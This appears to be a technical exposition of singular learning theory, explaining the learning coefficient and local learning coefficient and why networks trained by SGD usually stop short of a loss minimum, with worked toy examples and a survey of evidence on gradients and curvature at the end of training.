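# Learning coefficients for networks that SGD leaves short of a minimum

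## The learning coefficient and what its definition assumes

The learning coefficient is a number that measures how degenerate a statistical model is near its best parameters. A model is degenerate there if its parameters can move in some directions while the loss changes little or not at all. Sumio Watanabe introduced the coefficient in 2001, and it became the central quantity of singular learning theory, which studies models, including neural networks, in which many different parameters give the same predictions. Since 2023, researchers have estimated a local form of the coefficient for networks with up to 100 million parameters, to compare finished networks and to follow a network through training. However, the definition applies only at a minimum of one particular loss function, and training seldom ends at such a minimum.

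A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each vector w of d real numbers. In a neural network, w holds the weights. The data come from an unknown true distribution q. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(X|w) when X comes from q, and the training loss L_n(w) is the average of the same quantity over n samples. L_n changes with every new draw of samples, while L is a fixed function of w. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) explains that the learning coefficient is defined using L because "low loss" has no absolute meaning if the loss is random.

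Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a small batch of samples, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, and moves w a short way in the opposite direction. It never evaluates L, and it runs until someone stops it.

### Volume near a minimum

Take a parameter w* at which L has a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As the tolerance ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent at which it does so:

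V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d. In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) derives this law for any analytic L, meaning one that agrees with its Taylor series around each point. The exponent is always a positive rational number.

If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so plenty of near-optimal parameters remain even at tight tolerances. Furman and Lau also describe λ in bits. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying a parameter that meets the new tolerance takes λ more bits.

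The simplest case is the round bowl L = w1² + w2². The region where L < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area π·ε, so λ = 1, half the number of parameters. More generally, λ = d/2 at every minimum with curvature in all d directions, because the volume scales as ε^(d/2). Statisticians call a model regular if it has this curvature and no two parameter settings give the same distribution. Otherwise the model is singular.

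If L = w1²·w2⁴ and both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, then for a given w2 the condition L < ε allows |w1| up to √ε/w2² or 1, whichever is smaller. Integrating over w2 gives an area of 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the near-optimal region has an area of about 0.08, compared with roughly 0.00000003 for the bowl.

The third case will recur throughout:

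L(w1, w2) = (w1·w2 − 1)²

This loss arises from one of the smallest possible networks, y = w1·w2·x + noise, when the true slope is 1. Unit-variance noise and inputs with mean square 2 give exactly this loss, up to an additive constant. Only the product of the weights affects the predictions, so the minima form a curve, the hyperbola w1·w2 = 1, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

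We can find the coefficient at a point of the curve by changing coordinates to u = w1·w2 − 1 and v = w1. This change is valid near the curve because w1 is never zero there. The loss becomes u², so it depends on only one of the two coordinates. Over the stretch of the positive branch where w1 runs from 1/2 to 2, the region with L < ε has area 2·log(4)·√ε. Choosing a different stretch changes the factor in front of √ε but not the power, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point of the curve.

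If the true slope is 0 instead, the same network has a loss proportional to w1²·w2², and the minima form two crossing lines. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses this function to show where the logarithm comes from. The near-optimal area on the square is 2·√ε·(2 + log 1/ε), so λ is still 1/2, but the multiplicity m is 2 at the crossing. The coefficient and its multiplicity therefore depend on both the model and the true distribution.

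There is an equivalent definition that avoids volumes. Write φ for the prior, a probability density over parameters, and consider the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L(w*))^z·φ(w) dw

The integral converges when z has positive real part, and it extends to a function on the whole complex plane apart from isolated poles, all of them negative rational numbers. The largest pole sits at −λ, and its order is m. The worked cases show the agreement (constant priors omitted):

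| Loss | Region | V(ε) | ζ(z) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | unit disc | π·ε | π/(z + 1) | 1 | 1 |
| w1²·w2⁴ | square | 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2) | 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w1²·w2² | square | 2·ε^(1/2)·(2 + log 1/ε) | 4/(2z + 1)² | 1/2 | 2 |
| (w1·w2 − 1)² | strip along the curve | constant·ε^(1/2) | largest pole at −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The zeta function is useful because of Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities. For any analytic loss, there is a map w = g(u) that locally turns L − L(w*) into a product of even powers u1^(2k1)···ud^(2kd), and its volume factor into a product of powers u1^(h1)···ud^(hd) times a positive factor. The integral then splits into one-dimensional integrals, and λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). For the bowl, the substitution w1 = u1, w2 = u1·u2 gives u1²·(1 + u2²) with volume factor |u1|, so λ = (1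 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

Such a map is hard to find for a real network. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that broadly applicable formulas remain largely unknown even for networks with a single hidden layer, and derives upper bounds instead. Exact values are known for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together, and for a few other families.

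### Why the coefficient measures complexity

In Bayesian learning one does not pick a single parameter. One starts from the prior φ and reweights every parameter by the probability it gave to the data. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the total:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w))·φ(w) dw

This is the surprise, in natural-log units, of the whole model at the data set before any fitting. A lower value means that the model, prior included, predicted the data better. Watanabe's main theorem gives its size for large n:

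F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

The second and third terms follow from the volume law by a rough argument. With n samples, parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n get almost no weight, and those within about 1/n keep most of theirs. The integral is therefore about exp(−n·L_n(w*)) times V(1/n). Since V(1/n) is of order n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

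So λ·log n is the penalty for having to locate a model's good parameters. For regular models it equals (d/2)·log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) extends BIC to singular models. With a million samples, log n is about 13.8, so BIC would give the two-weight network a penalty of 13.8 for its two parameters. The correct penalty is 6.9, the same as for a regression with one slope.

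The penalty also affects which of several competing solutions the posterior favors. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compares two basins, a and b, with about equal loss. Their free energies differ by (λ_a − λ_b)·log n, so the basin with the smaller coefficient takes most of the posterior probability as n grows. With ten thousand samples, a basin with coefficient 1/4 is favored over one with coefficient 1 by about a thousand to one, ignoring constant factors. If the losses differ, the difference in n·L_n eventually outweighs the logarithmic term. A simpler but slightly less accurate solution can therefore dominate at small n, until a critical sample size beyond which the more accurate solution dominates.

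The learning coefficient λ also affects prediction error. The expected loss of the Bayesian prediction on a fresh sample equals the expected increase in F_n when n increases by one. Since λ·log n increases by about λ/n, the expected loss exceeds L(w*) by λ/n to leading order.

All of these results concern Bayesian learning, and Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The coefficient λ also measures complexity only relative to the model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, build a one-parameter model w⁸·f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f2(x), in which f1 is the identity function and f2 is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the squared error scales as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has coefficient 1/16. Near w = 1 it scales as (1 − w)², so the identity has coefficient 1/2. By this measure the lookup table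 is simpler than the identity, because this particular model stays close to the table over a wider range of w.

### The local coefficient and its conditions

Watanabe's coefficient is global, meaning that the volume covers the entire parameter space and w* is a best parameter in that whole space. This is awkward for neural networks, where we want to study the particular solution that training finds. Lau and colleagues therefore restrict the definition to a closed ball around a single local minimum w*. The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ(w*), is the volume exponent inside that ball. Furman and Lau describe the global coefficient as the smallest of the local coefficients over all global minima. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) concludes that the local coefficient at any one global minimum is an upper bound on the global value.

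Some conditions carry over from the global theory. The prior must be positive at w*, and the log-probabilities must be analytic in w because Hironaka's theorem is about analytic functions. Lau and colleagues point out that many of these assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Three other conditions matter more here.

**The definition assumes that w* minimises L on the ball.** L(w) − L(w*) is then nonnegative throughout the ball, so the near-optimal set shrinks to the set of minima as ε goes to zero, and its volume goes to zero. At a typical stopping point of SGD, the volume does not tend to zero, so there is no exponent to measure. The condition applies to the population loss L, so a parameter that exactly minimises L_n can still fail it.

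**No equally good point in the ball is more degenerate than w*.** Consider L = w1²·w2⁴ again, at the point (0, 0.1). Near this point w2 is almost constant, so the loss behaves like a multiple of w1² and the coefficient is 1/2. But a ball of radius 0.2 also includes part of the line w2 = 0, where the loss is also zero and the coefficient is 1/4. The volume of the low-loss region in that ball therefore shrinks as ε^(1/4), and the ball's free energy contains the term (1/4)·log n, so both reflect the coefficient of the more degenerate points on the line instead of the coefficient at the centre.

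In theory, a small enough ball always solves this problem. If the volume around w* shrinks at rate λ(w*) in such a ball, no smaller region inside it can have more volume, so no point there can have a lower exponent. In practice, the user of the sampling estimator has to choose the size of the neighbourhood through a tuning parameter. In the running example, every minimum on the hyperbola has the same coefficient, so the condition holds for any ball on which w* is a minimum.

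**Relatively finite variance holds.** Write r(x, w) = log p(x|w*) − log p(x|w) for the amount by which w* beats w on a single sample. Its mean is L(w) − L(w*). The condition is that some constant c > 0 satisfies

E[r(X, w)] ≥ c·E[r(X, w)²]

for every w in the ball. In words, a parameter that is nearly as good as w* on average must also be nearly as good on almost every sample.

The volume exponent depends only on L and can exist without this condition. The free energy, however, depends on L_n, which is random. Over n samples, the total loss at w exceeds the total loss at w* by n·(L(w) − L(w*)) on average, and the condition limits the random fluctuation around this average to roughly its square root, up to a constant. The region where the average difference is about 1 determines the integral. The fluctuation there is also about 1, so it only affects the bounded remainder.

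*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives an example in which the cap fails. The true distribution is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, and the model consists of Gaussians centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)), which lie close to the unit circle when a is small. Moving along this curve barely changes the distance from the truth, so the mean of r is only a⁴/2. But it does change the distribution, and the mean of r² is about a², so no constant c works as a goes to zero. Sample noise of order √n·a then spreads the posterior to values of a around n^(−1/6), and the excess loss falls as n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. With a million samples, the excess is of order 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶.

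The condition also requires all optimal parameters in the region to give the same distribution. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, study a case where they don't. They fit a single sigmoid curve to a symmetric trapezoid, and the best fit can follow either the rising side or the falling one. The two fits are mirror images with equal population loss, but one fits any given sample better by an amount of order √n. This adds a term −μ·√n to the free energy, which dominates λ·log n. Restricting the region to a small ball around either fit avoids the problem, because the ball contains only one of them and the model is regular there. This doesn't help with Watanabe's Gaussians, where the condition fails arbitrarily close to the minimum.

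The condition holds automatically if the model is regular, or if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. The second case covers the running example and any experiment in which a network learns from labels generated by another network of the same form. The condition is not guaranteed for a singular model that cannot represent the true distribution. Most networks trained on real data are of this kind, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for them.

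### Changing coordinates

The LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. On a small ball, such a map stretches volumes by a factor between two positive constants, c1 and c2. The new near-optimal volume therefore lies between c1·V(ε) and c2·V(ε), and constant factors do not change the exponent. Lau and colleagues stress that this argument depends on taking the limit as ε goes to 0, because the volume at any fixed ε is not invariant.

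In the running example, multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 moves the minimum (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) without changing any predictions. The second derivative of the loss across the curve rises from 4 to about 200, and the near-optimal strip becomes about seven times thinner. A measure of flatness based on curvature would rate the second solution far sharper than the first, though both are the same function and the LLC is 1/2 at both points. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection to curvature-based measures in 2017 for networks with rectified linear units, where the same rescaling is possible.

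Invariance requires the change of parameters to be smooth in both directions. If we replace a single parameter w with s = w³, the loss w² becomes |s|^(2/3) and the near-optimal interval has length 2·ε^(3/2). The exponent changes from 1/2 to 3/2 because the inverse map has infinite slope at zero. Adding a term to the definition that depends on ordinary distance in parameter space, such as a quadratic pull towards a chosen point, also breaks invariance. At any finite strength, such a term treats (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differently, even though the network computes the same function at both.

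## Where SGD stops

The definition of the LLC requires a local minimum of the population loss L. The parameter w0 where SGD stops can fall short of one in four ways. The gradient of L may be nonzero at w0, so a small step can still lower the loss. The gradient may vanish at a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. w0 may minimise the training loss L_n instead of L. Or it may minimise a loss that includes the weight decay many training runs add, a penalty proportional to the squared length of w.

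All four occur in the running example, L = (w1·w2 − 1)²:

| Stopping point | How it arises | L | Length of the gradient of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | training ends early | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0) | saddle: L falls towards (1, 1), rises towards (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1.0035, 1.0035) | minimum of L_n for 10,000 samples whose best-fitting slope is 1.007 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| (0.975, 0.975) | minimum of L + 0.05·(w1² + w2²) | 0.0025 | 0.14 |

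The last two points also have a nonzero gradient of L, but more training would not remove it, because each is a minimum of a loss other than L. The sampling gap shrinks with more data. The best-fitting slope typically differs from the true one by 1/√(2n), so the excess loss averages 1/(2n). The gap from a fixed weight decay does not depend on n. L has a whole curve of minima, but weight decay leaves only two isolated ones, (0.975, 0.975) and its negative.

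Researchers use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to tell a minimum from a saddle. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and any negative eigenvalue rules out a minimum. At the origin of the running example the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the origin is not a minimum. But a point with no negative eigenvalues may still not be a minimum. With three weights, the loss (w1·w2·w3 − 1)² has only zero eigenvalues at the origin, yet it falls towards (1, 1, 1).

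### Cross-entropy without a finite minimum

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is positive if the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence in the correct label.

If the network classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights of a linear output layer doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. Repeated doubling drives the loss towards zero, but no finite weights reach zero. None of these parameters is a local minimum, because scaling the output layer up slightly always lowers the loss.

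The simplest case of gradient descent stopping short of a minimum is a single weight with loss log(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10, and the gradient is about the same size as the loss. Gradient descent keeps increasing w, but w grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The recorded loss would look flat and the gradient would be near zero, even though the loss function has no minimum.

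Whether the population loss has a finite minimum depends on how noisy the labels are. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, the population loss in this example becomes 0.9·log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1·log(1 + e^w), with its minimum at w = log 9, about 2.2. A large network can still separate the training labels by memorising them, including the wrong ones. Training then raises its confidence beyond the best level for fresh data, and L can rise while L_n falls. Weight decay stops the weights from growing and gives the penalised loss a finite minimum. In language modelling, many words can follow the same context, so excessive confidence raises the population loss there too.

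### What keeps SGD away from a minimum

**Minibatch noise.** Even at an exact minimum of L_n, the gradient on a small batch is usually nonzero, so the next SGD step moves the weights away by the learning rate η times that gradient. In one dimension, with curvature h and batch gradients of variance σ², the variance of w settles at ησ²/(h·(2 − ηh)), where the noise balances the pull back toward the minimum. For small η, the excess loss then averages about ησ²/4, however long training continues.

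Near (1, 1) in the running example, h = 4, and batches of ten samples give σ² = 0.4. At η = 0.01 the excess loss is about 0.001, twenty times the sampling gap for 10,000 samples. The noise pushes SGD across the hyperbola but not along it, because every sample's gradient is a multiple of (w2, w1). *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows more generally that, for models linear in their input data, the noise covariance near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise vanishes along degenerate directions.

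Degeneracy also slows the approach to a minimum. On the loss w², gradient descent from w = 1 with η = 0.01 comes within a millionth of the minimum in about 700 steps. On w⁸, it is still at w = 0.11 after a million steps, although the loss there is only about 3·10⁻⁸. In two-dimensional simulations, *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* found that when the loss was degenerate in every direction at a line of minima, trajectories stalled on the line and did not move on to the more degenerate point at its end. In larger networks, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) report in *Almost Bayesian* that the weights keep drifting late in training, but more slowly than a random walk would, and they link the rate to the learning coefficient.

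**Large-step instability.** Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots by more at each step if η·h exceeds 2. At (1, 1) any η below 0.5 is stable, but at (10, 0.1), which computes the same function, η must stay below about 0.01. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that in full-batch training the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the weights oscillate while the loss still falls over many steps.

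Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of that coordinate's gradient size, or with AdamW, which adds weight decay. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, it replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, cancelled the negative curvature, and simulated training at a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation began to diverge at roughly the learning rate used in training. The instability disappeared at small batch sizes, and it did not return after a large enough cut in the learning rate.

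In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied both the batch size and the learning rate. They found an edge at small batches too, where minibatch noise drives the blow-up. So a run with small batches may still be in the unstable regime, but a different mechanism keeps it there.

Lowering the learning rate η shrinks the noise in SGD, which is why most runs end with a decay. Few runs need to lower it to zero. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the best final rate was a hundredth of the peak for a 210-million-parameter model and a millionth for a 124-million-parameter one, but performance differed little among final rates below a tenth of the peak. If the rate decays too fast, the steps become so short that SGD stops where it is, even if the loss is still high.

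Decaying the learning rate η can also raise the gradient. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) studies this effect in layers followed by normalisation. The overall scale of such a layer's weights doesn't affect the normalised output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Each gradient step therefore lengthens the weights, while weight decay of strength κ shortens them. The two effects balance when the ratio of gradient length to weight length is √(2κ/η). Cutting η a hundredfold raises this balance value tenfold, but the weights then change so slowly that the actual ratio lags behind it.

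Labs normally stop training well before convergence because the same compute lowers the loss more when used to train a larger model. Meterez and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens (word fragments), at a standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted their loss curves with a floor of about 2.502 plus a term that falls roughly as one over training time. On that fit, doubling the training time roughly halves the excess loss above the floor, and no finite run reaches the floor.

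### Gradients at the end of training

The clearest measurements come from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on ImageNet photos for 90 epochs (passes through the data), cutting the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. The loss levelled off at each learning rate, but the length of the training-loss gradient stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Extending a run with a constant learning rate of 0.01 to 300 epochs did not shrink the gradient, and the loss did not clearly fall after about epoch 50.

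Sampling error could make the gradient appear nonzero, because the norm of a gradient estimated from few images is too large on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate on increasingly large batches. The estimated norm fell from 2.68 on the smallest batch to 0.70 on about 164,000 images, and the last few doublings of batch size hardly changed it. A Transformer-XL language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, also kept a nonzero gradient under both constant and decaying learning rates.

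Lower constant learning rates gave larger gradient norms on ImageNet, which the one-dimensional formula would not predict. Zhang and colleagues argue heuristically that once the loss stops falling on average, the squared gradient norm should be proportional to the product of the learning rate, the curvature and the mean squared norm of the minibatch gradients. Curvature and noise both rose at the lower rates, so the product need not fall. They also prove that, for networks with suitably bounded weights, the average change in loss per step tends to zero even if the weights never converge.

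*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) shows the same separation in VGG16, a convolutional network, trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, four runs moved through different regions of weight space while their test accuracies settled to the same distribution. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a decaying learning rate, the training loss and its gradient both fell to about zero. With cross-entropy, this can also happen when the loss has no finite minimum.

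Published gradient norms for recent language models are harder to use because most are minibatch norms. The average squared norm of a minibatch gradient equals the squared norm of the full gradient plus a noise term inversely proportional to batch size. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) finds that norms shrink as batch size grows, as this relation predicts. Defazio argues that noise dominates the minibatch norm in single-pass training, so the norm would stay above zero even near a minimum.

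The trend in the gradient norm at the end of a run is also unreliable. In Defazio's 120-million-parameter model, trained on 200 billion tokens, the norm more than doubled towards the end, and a corrected form of weight decay largely removed the rise. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the norm fell during the final learning-rate decay of a Portuguese-language model.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports gradient norms on WikiText-103 for the open Pythia models: 89.4 at 70 million parameters, 20.2 at 1 billion and 21.7 at 2.8 billion. The models trained on a different distribution, and even a perfect minimum for one distribution generally has a nonzero gradient on another. Comparing norms between networks is also risky, because halving the weights of a normalised layer doubles its gradient without changing any prediction.

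### Curvature at the end of training

Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian are stronger evidence, since they rule out a minimum even where the gradient is zero. But estimating the Hessian from a small sample exaggerates them. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the negative part of a language model's spectrum grew as the sample shrank from 1% to 0.01% of the training data. Cai and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessians of fresh batches, so that directions specific to one batch average out.

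They still found a negative eigenvalue throughout language-model training, usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Their curvature measurements include weight decay, so these checkpoints are not minima of the penalised loss either.

Meterez and colleagues disagree with Cai and colleagues about the size of the negative eigenvalues. In Meterez and colleagues' 150-million-parameter model, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 sequences and much larger at 1,024. The directions with negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is nearly dead neurons, whose gradients are so small that Adam divides by almost zero. Cai and colleagues' method could miss such directions because it starts from the optimiser's momentum, and its accuracy guarantee requires that starting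 vector to overlap with the most negative direction. The two sets of runs also differ in weight decay and in how Adam averages past gradients.

The disagreement matters little for the LLC. Both papers measure the Hessian after applying Adam's scaling, which is positive and so changes the sizes of eigenvalues but not the number that are negative. The raw Hessian therefore has negative directions in both cases, apart from any that Cai and colleagues' weight-decay term cancels. The signs of eigenvalues near zero are uncertain, because large networks have a big cluster of eigenvalues that numerical methods cannot distinguish from zero. For this reason, *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts curvature as negative only if its magnitude exceeds 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue.

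At the largest scale, *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. The estimate used ten iterations on WikiText-2, and the model's training data are unknown. The paper calls the result only indicative.

### Saddles and local maxima

When a checkpoint has negative curvature, SGD may be passing a saddle rather than converging to it. In the running example, noiseless descent with η = 0.01 that starts a millionth away from the origin in the direction of (1, 1) takes about 700 steps to move away from the saddle. Without noise, descent converges to a saddle with negative curvature only from exceptional starting points. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) extends this result to some saddles without negative curvature, showing that the starting points that lead to them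 have total volume zero.

Minibatch noise can undo such guarantees. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) study the loss x·w²/2 for a single weight w in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. In one example, x is 1 or −2 with equal probability, so the average loss is −w²/4 and w = 0 is a maximum. At a learning rate of η = 1, each step multiplies w by 0 or 3. The mean of w grows by half at every step, but after 20 steps the chance that w is still nonzero is about one in a million. At η = 0.8, the factors are 0.2 and 2.6. Their product is below 1, so w again shrinks to the maximum in the long run. Below η = 0.5, the product exceeds 1 and SGD escapes.

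They also built a network with one hidden neuron, w2·(w1·x)², and a single input whose label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, the runs reached the global minima, where the loss is 2.25. At η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle with loss 2.5, and training diverged at slightly higher rates.

These cases are simplistic toy examples far from practice, as Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge. They depend on a constant learning rate within a particular range, on curvature that changes sharply from sample to sample, and on noise that vanishes exactly at the bad point. The last condition is the most plausible in real networks. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that, in a small network, SGD behaves very differently at saddles where a neuron's incoming weights are zero than at saddles where they are not. If the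 neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, every sample's gradient for that neuron is zero, so no noise pushes SGD away. No one has shown that a large network converges to such a point.

### How large the gaps are

None of these papers measures all four gaps on one network, so any ranking is a judgement. For a small classifier trained to near-zero loss on a fixed dataset, the largest gap is probably the difference between L_n and L, which under cross-entropy includes the pull towards infinite weights. Weight decay comes next, since it determines where the weights stop growing. The leftover gradient of the penalised training loss is small once the learning rate has decayed, and the evidence for saddles is the weakest. For a small regression network with plentiful synthetic data and a constant learning rate, minibatch noise can instead matter most, as it does in the running example.

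For a large language model, the main reason SGD stops short of a minimum is probably that a finite budget and finite steps leave a nonzero gradient. The gap is larger at the early checkpoints where researchers also compute LLC estimates. Negative curvature is the second most important reason. It is well documented, but nobody has established how much further the loss could fall along those directions. Weight decay ranks third. It shifts the target by a fixed amount, and some researchers go further and propose that SGD settles at the minimum of a different function. The difference between training and population loss matters least if the model sees each token about once, because every batch is then a fresh sample from the population.

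## Why the definition fails away from a minimum

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of L, and the point w0 where SGD stops is usually not one. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) restates this condition. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) counts it as an obstacle because researchers often want to study networks that have not reached a minimum.

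We can ignore the condition and put w0 into the formulas. Each way of doing so gives a definite answer, but none of the answers depends on how degenerate the network is.

### The volume below a threshold

In the running example at (1, 0.5), the network's slope is 0.5 and the true slope is 1. The loss is 0.25 and the gradient is (−0.5, −1), so increasing either weight lowers the loss. Within a disc of radius 0.1 around this point, the definition uses the area of the region where L(w) − L(w0) < ε. That region includes every point with a lower loss than the centre, which is every point in the disc with w1·w2 > 0.5. These points fill 49.2% of the disc, slightly less than half because the hyperbola w1·w2 = 0.5 curves as it passes through the centre.

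The tolerance ε only adds a thin strip along the hyperbola. The area is 54.9% of the disc at ε = 0.01 and 49.3% at ε = 0.0001, and it never drops below 49.2%. Because the area tends to a positive constant as ε goes to 0, its exponent is 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues write the coefficient as the limit of ε·(d/dε) log V(ε), the slope of V on a log-log plot. In this disc the slope is about 0.10 at ε = 0.01 and 0.001 at ε = 0.0001. The slope goes to zero with any number of parameters, because the loss is nearly linear on a small enough ball, so about half the ball has lower loss than w0.

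Since λ is positive at every minimum, an exponent of 0 would rank every unfinished network as more degenerate than every finished one.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker apply the threshold to L(w) itself, without subtracting the loss at the centre. This makes no difference at a minimum with zero loss. At (1, 0.5), however, the lowest loss in the disc is about 0.15, so the region is empty at any smaller tolerance, and the exponent is infinite by convention. The nearest minimum is about 0.39 away. A disc with a radius larger than that gives 1/2, which is the coefficient of the hyperbola of minima, not of the centre.

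### The absolute difference

The zeta function has a related problem because it raises L(w) − L(w0) to the power z, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is not real. An obvious fix is to use the absolute value |L(w) − L(w0)|, so that the volume covers only parameters whose loss is within ε of the loss at w0.

Near (1, 0.5), this region is a strip along the hyperbola w1·w2 = 0.5. Its width is 2ε divided by the length of the gradient, which is about 1.12. The strip's area within the disc of radius 0.1 is therefore about 0.36·ε, so the exponent is 1.

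The exponent is 1 wherever the gradient is nonzero. At such a point w0, the implicit function theorem lets us use u = L(w) − L(w0) as one of the d local coordinates. In these coordinates the region is |u| < ε, and its volume is proportional to ε. The zeta function becomes a multiple of ∫|u|^z du, whose largest pole is at −1.

Algebraic geometers call this exponent the real log canonical threshold. For a function f, it is the largest s for which |f|^(−t) has a finite integral near the point for every t below s. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, studies it for functions that change sign, and gives the value 1 for any smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The set L(w) = L(w0) is such a surface near w0 when the gradient there is nonzero.

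Any nonzero slope, however small, gives a network with a million parameters the value 1, whether its loss depends on all of them or only one. In one of Jaudon's examples, x² + y² + z² + t·z, the threshold at the origin is 3/2 if t = 0 and 1 for every other t. Adding such a linear term to a bowl in a million dimensions would lower the value from 500,000 to 1. In the running example, the value instead rises from 1/2 on the hyperbola of minima to 1 at any point just off it. Even tiny errors in locating the minimum would therefore erase rankings. A bowl with λ = 1 and the running example with λ = 1/2 would tie if SGD stopped slightly short in both.

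### Saddles

The running example has its saddle at the origin, where L = 1. The loss relative to the saddle is L − 1 = −2·w1·w2 + (w1·w2)². On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below 1 wherever the weights have the same sign, which is half the square. The volume below the threshold again tends to a constant, so its exponent is 0.

For the absolute difference, the region is approximately |w1·w2| < ε/2, a cross with arms along the two axes. Its area is about 2ε·(1 + log(2/ε)). The exponent is 1, as on a slope, but the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity m equal to 2. This agrees with a rule for products of powers in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010), under which the multiplicity is the number of weights that attain the smallest ratio. Here both weights attain it, with a ratio of 1/1.

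At a nondegenerate saddle, where the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the logarithm appears only when there are two parameters. With three or more, the exponent and m are both 1, as they are on an ordinary slope, so we cannot use the absolute difference to tell the saddle from a slope.

Degenerate saddles can have smaller exponents. The Hessian of w2² − w1³ has no negative eigenvalue at the origin, yet the function falls as w1 increases, and Jaudon gives its threshold as 5/6. The threshold is therefore somewhat sensitive to degeneracy, but it has an upper bound. If the loss both rises and falls around w0, the set of parameters with loss exactly L(w0) separates the higher region from the lower one, so it has dimension d − 1. Jaudon proves that the threshold is then at most 1.

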